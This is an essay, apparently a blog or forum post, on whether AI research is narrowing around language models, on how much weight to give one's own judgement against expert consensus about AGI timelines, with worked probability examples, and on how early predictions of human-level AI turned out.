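In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue a method that everyone, including them, thinks is less promising. Suppose that 100 researchers working on the favoured method have a 60% chance of solving a problem, and that 90 would have a 59% chance. If the other ten have a 10% chance with a different method, and the two chances are independent, the community's overall chance is 1 − 0.41 × 0.90, or 63.1%, about three percentage points higher than if all 100 used the favoured method.

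Ambition can encourage this division of labour. If a successful team shares the credit equally, each of the 90 can expect 0.59/90, or about 0.7% of it, while each of the ten can expect 0.10/10, or 1%. A researcher who cares only about credit would join the smaller team, even though she is confident that the other method is better. Her choice is therefore only weak evidence that she believes in the method she works on.

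Economists have been more pessimistic about such incentives. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews several of their models. In one, by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would be better off preserving an alternative. In another, firms race to pursue the research that pays soonest and neglect research with larger benefits later. In general, someone who preserves an alternative captures only part of the benefit, because others can use it too if the dominant technology fails.

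If Kitcher's incentive is stronger, able researchers should leave language models for neglected methods as the main field becomes crowded, but if the economists are right, they should stay. Some have left, including Yann LeCun, who founded a company to pursue an alternative. But a few well-known departures don't show what thousands of less famous researchers are doing.

### Equipment, money and eminent colleagues

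An idea may also succeed because it suits the available equipment. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery. As Klinger and colleagues explain, researchers had many of the key ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s. A crucial piece of equipment was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games. Once neural networks ran well on GPUs, they attracted investment that paid for more data and computers, which made the networks better.

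This kind of feedback can lock an industry into one design. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor cooled by ordinary water, although it was less suitable for civilian use. In AI, the link between methods and equipment seems to be getting closer. AAAI says in the introduction to its report that hardware and AI systems are developing together more than at any time in the past three decades, and that more researchers now work for companies because companies have the hardware.

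The hardware lottery is a serious explanation only for methods that need a different type of machine. Chips that are good at the arithmetic of language models are also good for many other methods, and investors who have already bought them can reuse them. For a method that does need different hardware, one could compare it with a neural network on the same computing budget, then check whether the gap shrinks on chips that suit the method. However, companies may not design such chips until the method looks promising, and the method may need those chips to show promise.

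Senior scientists can affect what others work on, too. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues published a study of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge an established leader. This is good evidence that eminent scientists can deter newcomers in the life sciences. The finding may not apply well to AI, where several of the most eminent people criticize the main approach and would presumably welcome a challenge to it.

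A field's size may matter as well. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans examined citations among about 90 million papers and found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new work becomes less likely to displace them. A plausible reason is that people with too much to read fall back on what everyone else has read. AI is a good candidate for this problem. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and about 19,800 in 2025. If Chu and Evans's finding holds for AI, its most-cited papers should stay on top for longer as the conferences grow.

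Yet researchers in this large field still take up new topics quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers from before 2021 on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. There were about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. So a new idea can spread through the field in three years if it gives visibly better results. But diffusion models are still neural networks running on GPUs, so their rise does not show that researchers would as readily adopt a method that needed different skills and machines.

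### How narrow AI research has become

Concern that AI research is narrowing is older than ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues used software to sort AI papers on a preprint server by topic and measured how evenly they were spread. They found that topic diversity had stopped growing in the years before their study. Research involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power.

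Language models are taking up a rapidly growing share of papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of that year's total. In software engineering research, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports an even larger change. AI papers rose from 13.1% of the total in 2018 to 54.7% in 2025, and papers on language models alone made up 43.4%.

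Other research can grow even as language models take up a larger share of papers. Of the 8,733 papers the five conferences accepted in 2022, at least 8,390 did not have language models as a keyword. By 2025 there were about 16,080 such papers, nearly twice as many. In software engineering, the number of papers without any AI rose slightly between 2018 and 2025, from 332 to 348. But in research on software requirements and design, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* found that non-AI papers fell by about eight a year while AI papers rose by only about five.

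A different measure suggests that language models did not start the narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms used in pairs of papers and rates a field as more diverse when its papers have less in common. In computer science, diversity was declining well before 2022, and the decline has slowed slightly since 2021. Such measures can easily mislead. Diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but much of the drop disappeared once the analysis left out 105 stock phrases, because the papers had converged more in their wording than in their subjects.

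Overall, these figures do not support the claim that nobody is working on anything else. But they count papers, and the small experiments in a hundred papers may use less computing power than one company uses to train a single language model. A critic who says that alternatives lack resources could be right even though the number of papers on them is rising. Testing that would require knowing how much computing power goes to each method, which companies seldom disclose.

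Khanbayov and Kurban also predict which research topics will take off, using patterns in publication numbers that tend to come before a sudden rise. They tested these patterns against the rises of 2023 to 2025, and about 27% of the topics they flagged took off, twice the base rate of 13.5%. For 2026 to 2028 they flag reasoning, AI agents, language models that also handle images or sound, document retrieval, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Most of these extend language models. World models are the main exception, and a sharp rise in research on them would suggest that the field can still change direction.

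### Would someone have found a better method already?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes that language models will never reach AGI and that a different learning algorithm, more like the brain's, will reach it with far less computing power. In 2025 he replied to the objection that, with so much money at stake, somebody should already have found a much better method if there were one.

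Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that they could have made many years earlier. But it does happen, because some ideas are very hard to find even though they look simple in hindsight. His examples include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which mathematicians had still not proved when he wrote, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame.

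His strongest evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It can learn languages, invent sciences and run companies, and nobody knows how it works. So there must be at least one powerful way of learning that researchers have not discovered, despite decades of trying. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks current methods are the only possible ones, but it does not show that the missing method is simple or that a small team could find it soon.

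The more thoroughly people have searched for a better method, the more their failure to find one counts against its existence. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that there is a much better method within reach of today's researchers. If the search so far had a 60% chance of finding such a method, its failure should lower her confidence to about 29%. If the chance was only 10%, her confidence should fall only to about 47%. Total spending on AI is a poor measure of how thorough the search has been, because spending on larger language models does little to turn up a different method. Byrnes's guess that the better algorithm can run on a single gaming GPU makes the failure harder for him to explain, because thousands of people could then afford to look for it.

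Critics of his essay offered a stronger form of the objection. They argued that a new method would probably first appear in a weak version, which people would combine with language models and improve over several years. One critic added that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, and researchers who copied only some of them should therefore see some benefit. Another participant replied that this doesn't follow, because although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

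Byrnes expects little warning before the new method surpasses people in nearly every field. He guesses this will take between zero and thirty person-years of further work once the method does anything impressive that language models can't. If he is right, the lack of a promising rival today is hardly any evidence against a better method, but it is considerable evidence if his critics are right, because early versions should already be visible. He also thinks language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, a claim that is easier to test.

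## How much weight to give one's own judgement

Byrnes stands by his argument about language models, although he knows that many researchers think he is wrong. Anyone who has read both sides is in a similar position, because she has her own impression of the arguments and knows that capable people disagree with it. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s about how much that disagreement alone should change her confidence.

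### Disagreement between equals

The debate usually starts with epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence about a question and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Apart from the disputed sum, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. Christensen concludes that each should become much less confident in their own answer and consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

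Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view, in the same year. Before the bill arrived, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, both were equally likely to be right. Seeing the two answers gives them no reason to change that estimate. Elga also points out that someone who always favours her own answer will believe, after a hundred disagreements, that she was right in most of them. She will then conclude, without having checked a single bill, that she is the better calculator.

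Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the peers started with. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim. One researcher reads it correctly and says 20%, while her equally able colleague misreads it and says 80%. Under that view, both should move to 50%, and both are then equally reasonable, even though only one made a mistake. Kelly thinks the person who reasoned better may stay closer to 20%. He accepts that peers' opinions are evidence too, and that if enough peers agree, their opinions can outweigh one person's reading of the original evidence.

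Kelly may well be right about what makes a belief justified, but his view is hard to apply, since the colleague who misread the evidence also thinks she reasoned better. Christensen's remedy is to judge the other person's reliability without using the disputed reasoning. If the friend had said each diner owed $450, more than the whole bill, one could dismiss his answer without relying on one's own calculation. A critic of scaling can likewise dismiss an optimist's view if she finds a plain error in his data, but not if her only evidence of his poor judgement is his optimism.

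Arguments about AI are also much more complicated than disagreements over a restaurant bill. Elga says that the two sides in disputes such as the one over abortion disagree about so many connected questions that neither will regard the other as a peer. People who disagree about scaling often also disagree about what benchmarks measure and what counts as understanding. Each side can then decide that the other has poor judgement and ignore it, so the equal weight view may lower people's confidence least in the disputes where they are most confident.

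### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot agree to disagree. They must have the same prior, or credences before seeing any evidence, and both must update by the rules of probability. Their current credences in a claim must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Their credences are then equal, even if they have seen completely different evidence.

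A rational person's credence reflects her evidence. If a colleague whom I know to be rational says 30% and I say 60%, I learn that he has seen something discouraging, and I should lower my estimate. If he hears my new figure and barely changes his own, I learn something about how strong his evidence is. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that when the number of possible situations is finite, such an exchange ends in agreement after finitely many rounds.

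When two people share their estimates, the figure they agree on need not lie between the two they started with. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) uses an example from Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins, and both land heads. You see one coin, another person sees the other, and each of you says that the probability of two heads is one half. Each of you now knows that the other saw heads, because anyone who saw tails would have said zero. You should therefore both be certain of two heads, whereas averaging your answers would leave you at one half.

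The same thing happens to a lesser degree with ordinary evidence. If two researchers start at 50% and each reaches 60% through a separate test, each test favours the claim by 1.5 to 1. Together they favour it by 2.25 to 1, which gives 69%. If both researchers had relied on the same test, 60% would still be right. So anyone combining opinions has to know how much of the evidence behind them is shared, which also determined the effective number of independent experts.

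People who argue about AGI don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. They start with different assumptions about how minds work, they make mistakes in reasoning, and they seldom know each other's credences, since surveys record only which boxes people ticked and people may make public statements to raise money or win attention. Their continuing disagreement is therefore consistent with the theorem, which gives neither side grounds for assuming that the other is at fault.

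### The case for strong modesty

Lewis, a former doctor who was working on biological risks when he wrote his essay, defends the extreme position that in virtually all cases the opinions of one's peers and superiors should mostly determine how confident one is in a claim. He thinks one's own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After a long discussion, Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so his credence should be 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, and Lewis thinks they should adopt 0.6 too, because the correct credence can't depend on whose brain one happens to have.

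The benefit can be measured by squaring the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. In both cases, the midpoint scores better than picking one of the two credences at random would on average. It may not be the best credence, as the coin example shows, and Lewis concedes in a note that simple averaging doesn't quite work as a rule for peers.

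Adam knows his own reasons, but Lewis argues that he shouldn't use them to adjust the average of 0.6, because his 0.8 already sums them up. If he moves back towards his own view, he counts them twice. When the other person is an expert, an amateur's own reading of the arguments may deserve hardly any weight. Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, since checking the sundial adds practically nothing once you have read the clock.

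Some philosophers go as far as he does. *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip's survey of the literature, describes a "strong view", held by Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski among others, that people without expertise should set their own judgement aside and believe the experts. A perfect reasoner could give her own assessment a small weight, but real people tend to give theirs too much, so they may do better to give it none. Jennifer Lackey's strongest objection is that people must be able to reject what an expert says when it is obviously absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection works better against deferring to a single expert than to a wide consensus, since it is hard to imagine nearly all genuine experts saying something absurd.

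Lewis also discusses the person who thinks she has a decisive argument. A student in a first economics course learns that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage. Then she finds out that economists are deeply divided about minimum wages. They surely remember their first course, so they probably know something that she doesn't. In the same way, every AI researcher knows that a language model learns by predicting text. They may underrate that as an objection to scaling, but they don't disagree because they haven't heard it.

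If the argument is new, Lewis recommends publishing it and seeing how many experts change their minds. He credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to test this properly. The critic and a sceptic bet on whether the argument will change an expert's mind, then hire the expert to read it, and the loser pays the fee. A critic who won't take such a bet presumably doesn't expect her argument to persuade qualified people, and she should ask herself why.

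### How a matter seems and what to conclude

If everyone follows Lewis's advice, people may count the same opinion several times. Suppose that Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam, who stays at 0.8. Charlie, another peer, looks at the tree and thinks 0.4. He averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6. But the three original impressions were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average about 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times. When thousands of people do this, a view can look well supported even though hardly anyone finds it convincing.

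Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. One is how likely the claim seems "by my lights", and the other is how likely one thinks it is "all things considered", after taking account of everyone else's views. Beatrice can say that the tree seems to her 40% likely to be an oak, but that she would bet as if it were 60%. Lewis recommends that she tell other people the first figure, because it reflects what she can add to their information, and use the second for her own decisions.

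A respondent who ticked "unlikely" in the AAAI survey of scaling may have been reporting her own assessment or the view she thought was common in her department, and the survey did not separate the two. Surveys could collect both a respondent's own impression and her final answer after considering what others think. If most researchers' own impressions were more favourable to scaling than their final answers, or less, that would show that the consensus existed mainly because people believed there was one.

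Philosophers also object that strong modesty defeats itself. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists accept anything like it, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. He replies that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and proposes to be modest about everything except modesty. Elga defended a similar exemption in 2010, arguing that no rule for weighing opinions can coherently recommend following a rival rule. Such an exemption looks like special pleading, though milder rules have much the same problem. Deciding whose opinions to average is a more serious difficulty for someone trying to form a view about AI.

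### Choosing the experts

Lewis imagines somebody in the early 1940s who wonders whether far more powerful explosives are coming. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The modest person has to know which group to ask, and finding out requires some of the physics she hoped to avoid. She might still get the answer indirectly, by looking at which way opinions moved when the two groups talked to each other, or at what governments with access to both decided to do.

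In a public conversation, Lewis and Habryka (2018) discussed how far this problem extends. Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, brought up superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments who often beat specialists at predicting political events. On cold fusion, he said he would be torn between a good physicist and a superforecaster with a week to study the subject. Lewis expected subject knowledge to matter more than forecasting skill. He also warned that people who can choose and weight the experts can get whatever answer they want.

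The danger is obvious for AGI, since someone who wants a low probability can consult academics who distrust scaling, and someone who wants a high one can consult staff at the leading companies. Worsnip explains why it is hard to find a neutral rule for deciding who counts as an expert. If experts are people publicly recognized as experts, they are easy to identify but may be unreliable. If they are people who are usually right, they deserve deference, but a novice can't identify them without already knowing many of the answers. He tentatively suggests accepting public status unless there is strong reason to think the person unreliable.

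Under the strict form of modesty, a person's argument about the disputed question can't itself count as such a reason, because one has to choose the experts first and then accept what they conclude. Someone replying to Lewis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, finds this arbitrary. If I am choosing between two doctors' views on sleeping pills, I may discount the one who believes in homeopathy. It would be odd if I had to give him full weight when he then used homeopathy to defend his view. The same writer concedes that a layman with bad ideas about trade could use this freedom to dismiss every trade economist. The freedom is reasonable if one can recognise a bad argument of that kind, but dangerous otherwise.

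Lewis usefully suggests working out the structure of a hard question oneself and consulting experts about its parts. Astronomers once thought space travel impossible. They agreed with the early rocket engineers about how much acceleration it required, but were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, which the engineers knew more about. For AGI, one could ask chip engineers how much computing power will be available, machine-learning researchers what more of it is likely to achieve, and economists or forecasters how quickly funding will arrive. Each group would answer only for its own field. One still has to combine the answers correctly and notice if a part is missing.

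Huemer advises ordinary people to suspend judgement when qualified experts simply disagree, because if the experts haven't settled a question, ordinary people probably won't either. Applied to the prospects of scaling, this advice would rule out much of the confidence on both sides, including an estimate as low as 2%.

### When incentives let an outsider win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects this whole approach. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. He thinks this depends on the incentives of the people who would otherwise have done it.

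Yudkowsky compares other cases with the price of a large company's shares. Anyone who noticed that the price was wrong could make money by trading, and the trading would correct it, so an amateur should not expect to find a mistake. In other areas, nobody may have such a motive. Yudkowsky believed that Japan's central bank was keeping too little money in circulation, at enormous cost to the country. Its governors did not gain personally by choosing a better policy, and an economist who knew better could not get rich by correcting them. Similarly, when standard light therapy failed to relieve his partner's winter depression, he filled their home with more than a hundred bright bulbs, which he says helped. He had found no study of this obvious idea.

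Yudkowsky describes several ways such failures can last. The people who decide may not be those who benefit. Those who would benefit may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Or an improvement may require several parties to change at once, so that none gains by changing alone. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a post that discusses the book, says it advises readers to judge from the incentives in each case whether experts could have missed a good idea, and to avoid general rules about how far to trust them. The post agrees but considers the point fairly obvious.

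In AI, how much weight an outsider should give her own judgement depends on the claim. If she thinks she has found a cheap change to training that makes language models much better, she is probably mistaken, because any laboratory would profit greatly from finding it. She has a better chance of being right when she doubts a company's forecast that AGI is near. Employees have little to gain by saying publicly that the forecast is too early, and an outsider can't easily profit from the error, because selling the company's shares is a bet on its revenue more than on AGI. But academic sceptics also have little incentive to be accurate, since a professor loses almost nothing if his doubts turn out, fifteen years from now, to have been wrong.

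In an essay from about the same time, Lewis thinks that explanations of this kind have limited force, because they show how the experts could be wrong but don't answer the question "How are you better?" Drug companies want results that favour their products, but such results are easier to get if the drug works, so even research done for bad motives tends towards the truth. If economists have a political bias, an amateur probably has one too, and knows less economics. Even a favourable review of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) on the Bayesian Investor blog says that people who claim to detect such failures need decent evidence that they are above average.

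Lewis demands a track record from contrarians. He grants that mavericks are sometimes right, but they are wrong more often, and people forget those cases. The best contrarians he knows of resemble venture capitalists in that their bold guesses are right more often than chance would suggest, but most are still wrong. When one of them attacks a consensus, he thinks people should trust the consensus somewhat less but not adopt the contrarian's view.

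Luck makes even a good record hard to interpret. Suppose a thousand people each make five bold claims, each with a 20% chance of being right. On average, about seven of them will get at least four right without any special ability. Those seven will be famous, and few people will hear about the other 993. Lewis's demand is therefore fair, but to meet it a contrarian has to list all her predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, so that the failures are counted too.

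### Yudkowsky's own record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied this test to Yudkowsky himself in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had said publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals, was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many readers had taken his word for it. Garfinkel called Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology "at best fairly mixed". As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction soon and his own team to be able to build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

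After a long discussion online, Garfinkel published reflections on what he had got wrong. His aim had been critical, and he had picked the examples that came to mind without explaining how he chose them. He had also claimed that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers, without showing how to balance the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. Measuring Yudkowsky's accuracy would require all his predictions, which Garfinkel had not collected.

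Garfinkel stood by his claim that originality and reliability are different. The first person to take an idea seriously may be attached to it, and may have been early only because he was confident before the evidence justified it. If the physicist who devised the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were still alive, he would not necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in the discussion. He argued that anyone who has done original work will have made mistakes, and that researchers with better records often have them because they never made a large claim. He also noted that someone who states her own impressions contributes more than someone who reports her colleagues' average opinion, but will look worse calibrated. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and proposed correcting for it. If Yudkowsky is 90%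 sure of his main claims and Ngo gives them 10%, one could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it a weight of 0.3. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, which is about twice Ngo's figure and less than a quarter of Yudkowsky's.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact figures can matter enormously to someone making a decision. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the risk from AI, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

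Ngo and Garfinkel are both right, but about different uses of an expert. Someone deciding which arguments to study should look for originality, and a few spectacular errors hardly matter. Those errors matter a lot to someone who wants to adopt an expert's probability estimate, because the expert then needs to be well calibrated. Eminent critics of language models and the heads of AI companies have built or discovered enough that their arguments deserve attention, but whether to trust a figure such as 99% from them depends on how their earlier estimates turned out.

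### Combining two credences

Suppose you study the arguments carefully and put the chance of AGI by some date at 2%, while the relevant experts put it at 50%. If you give your view and theirs equal weight, the ordinary average is 26%.

Another method is to average the log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is equivalent to taking the square root of their product, which is √(1/49 × 1) = 1/7. Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 12.5%. With unequal weights, you raise each side's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying. The table also shows the results if you give yourself a weight of 0.1 and the experts 0.9.

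| Method | Equal weights | Weight of 0.1 on your own view |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 26% | 45.2% |
| Average of log-odds | 12.5% | about 40% |

Giving your own judgement a weight of about 0.1 can be reasonable. If the errors of thousands of experts are so correlated that together they count as only ten independent people, and you are as reliable as any of those ten, your weight should be one eleventh. To end up below 5% by averaging log-odds, you would have to give yourself a weight of about 0.76, which is about three times the weight of all the experts together. With ordinary averaging, you would need about 0.94.

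Neither method is right for every case. Ordinary averaging suits cases where one side has the right answer and you don't know which. Averaging log-odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether you combine the opinions before or after taking new evidence into account. If you and the experts agree that a new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, your odds become 2 to 49 and theirs 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 to 7, double what they were before. With ordinary averaging, combining before the update gives about 41%, while combining after it gives about 35%.

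The drawback of averaging log-odds is that one extreme figure can dominate the result. If you had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the equally weighted result would fall from 12.5% to about 1%, while the ordinary average would hardly change, at 25%. A credence of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever the experts thought. The method is therefore reliable only if people who give extreme figures have extremely strong evidence for them.

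### Why near-zero credences are hard to earn

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low figures usually claim too much. They were writing about risks such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The argument could also contain a mistake. Writing *X* for the event and *A* for the soundness of the argument,

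P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In the example, the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

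Suppose you are 90% sure that an argument proves language models can never become AGI, and you would put the chance that they will at 20% if the argument is unsound. Your overall estimate is then 0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Few arguments about AI deserve even 90% confidence, but to get down to 0.1% while keeping the 20% fixed, you would have to be 99.5% sure that the argument is sound.

To show how often careful work goes wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain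 a mistake. An argument that scaling will run out of training data, for example, relies on a theory of how performance depends on data, a model of which data count, and an estimate of how much remains. If these can fail independently, someone who is 95% sure of each should be only about 86% sure of all three.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the 2% falls to 0.2%. But arguments against language models often share an assumption, such as that the models recombine what they have read without forming general concepts. If one argument's failure gives the other a 50% chance of failing, both fail 5% of the time, and the 2% falls only to 1%.

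Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to very high estimates, so an optimist who is 99.9% sure that current methods will lead to AGI has the same problem. It barely changes moderate views. For example, a critic might have an argument that implies a 60% chance that scaling will fail, but would say 50% if the argument turned out to be worthless. If she is 90% sure of the argument, she only has to lower her estimate to 59%.

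### A forecast of less than 0.1%

In October 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the probability of AGI within seven years was well below 0.1%, and put his confidence in that judgement at more than 95%. He mentioned in support that about three quarters of AI experts do not think scaling up language models will lead to AGI.

Those experts made a much weaker claim. An AAAI respondent who ticked "unlikely" might have given scaling a 5% or a 35% chance of producing AGI. If a third of that chance fell before 2032, she would give scaling about a 2% or 12% chance of producing AGI by then. Even the lower figure is more than fifteen times the post's limit. The survey question also didn't cover other ways of building AGI. A majority for "unlikely" therefore doesn't support a figure of one in a thousand, and pooling the contributor's credence with the experts' would raise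 it considerably.

His two figures are also hard to reconcile, because doubt about the probability of a single event has to be included in that probability. If he is 95% sure that the probability is below 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that it is higher. If it averages 10% in those cases, his overall probability is at least 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%, which is five times his own limit.

The post's other reasons included language models' poor performance on practical work, signs of diminishing returns from scaling, and several confident predictions by AI leaders that had failed. By Lewis's test, the failed predictions don't show that the critic forecasts any better. He would need a forecasting record of his own to show that.

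The weakest step concerned methods other than language models. The contributor wrote that even if somebody soon discovered the right idea, it was extremely unlikely to lead to a working AGI within seven years. A commenter who also doubts that language models will become AGI replied that in 2018 the progress of the next seven years would have sounded just as absurd. He would not have objected to a figure below 20%. The contributor answered that his judgement was an intuition from watching the field, and pointed out that 41 years had passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. Both examples are fair, and they differ enough to support a wide range of estimates. If language models have no chance and there is a 10% chance that somebody finds the right idea early enough, the chance of then finishing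 in time must be under 1% to keep the overall chance below 0.1%, and an intuition can't justify that much precision.

None of this shows that AGI by 2032 is likely. A sceptic who put the probability at 5% could have made all of the post's arguments without claiming more than those arguments support.

### Believing a minority view and working on it

On the usual view, whether a dissenter should hold her belief depends on her evidence, not on the belief's usefulness to society. Worsnip describes a worry about the social effects of deference, which goes back to John Stuart Mill: if everyone defers to the experts, society may stop testing unusual opinions and discovering the experts' mistakes.

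Lewis thinks a researcher can develop her own model and argue publicly that the experts are wrong, while still recognising that her approach will probably fail. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues against the consensus in his own research but says that a dissenter who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy. This attitude allows a field to divide its labour between methods that are likely and unlikely to succeed without anyone deceiving themselves.

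A funder can likewise back projects that she expects to fail. If she supports twenty new approaches to AI, each with an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, though each team should still expect to fail.

Lewis admits that many people may find this attitude impossible to keep up for a whole career, and that overconfidence may be part of what drives original research. He thinks the community should tolerate and correct for that overconfidence, but not treat it as a virtue. A researcher who can manage both credences should use them for different purposes. If she gives her rival to language models a 40% chance of success on her own judgement, and 5% after taking account of everyone else's, she should tell her colleagues 40%, labelled as her own impression, so that they can see what her work adds. She should use the 5% when deciding how much of her savings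 to put into the company.

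## How predictions of human-level AI have turned out

If contrarians should have to show a track record, so should the researchers they disagree with. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and critics still quote the early predictions as a reason to distrust today's. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much past hype should count against current forecasts. Some predictions were as optimistic as their reputation suggests, but later writers had exaggerated others, and a journalist may have invented one of the most famous.

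### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He didn't say when that would happen, but he predicted that within ten years computers would become world chess champion and write music that critics would value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, forty years after the talk.

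Many of the first AI researchers were confident partly because they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these principles in chess and apply them elsewhere. But when Deep Blue won, it could only play chess, so an earlier victory would not have brought general intelligence much closer.

Simon's best-known prediction dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines are also able to do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon expected people to keep some jobs, but he still predicted that machines would be technically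 able to do any human work by 1980, and that prediction was wrong.

The mathematician I.J. Good revised his predictions over time, and both of the date ranges he gave were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones differ slightly, but after eleven years of research his central estimate had moved from 20 years away to 24.

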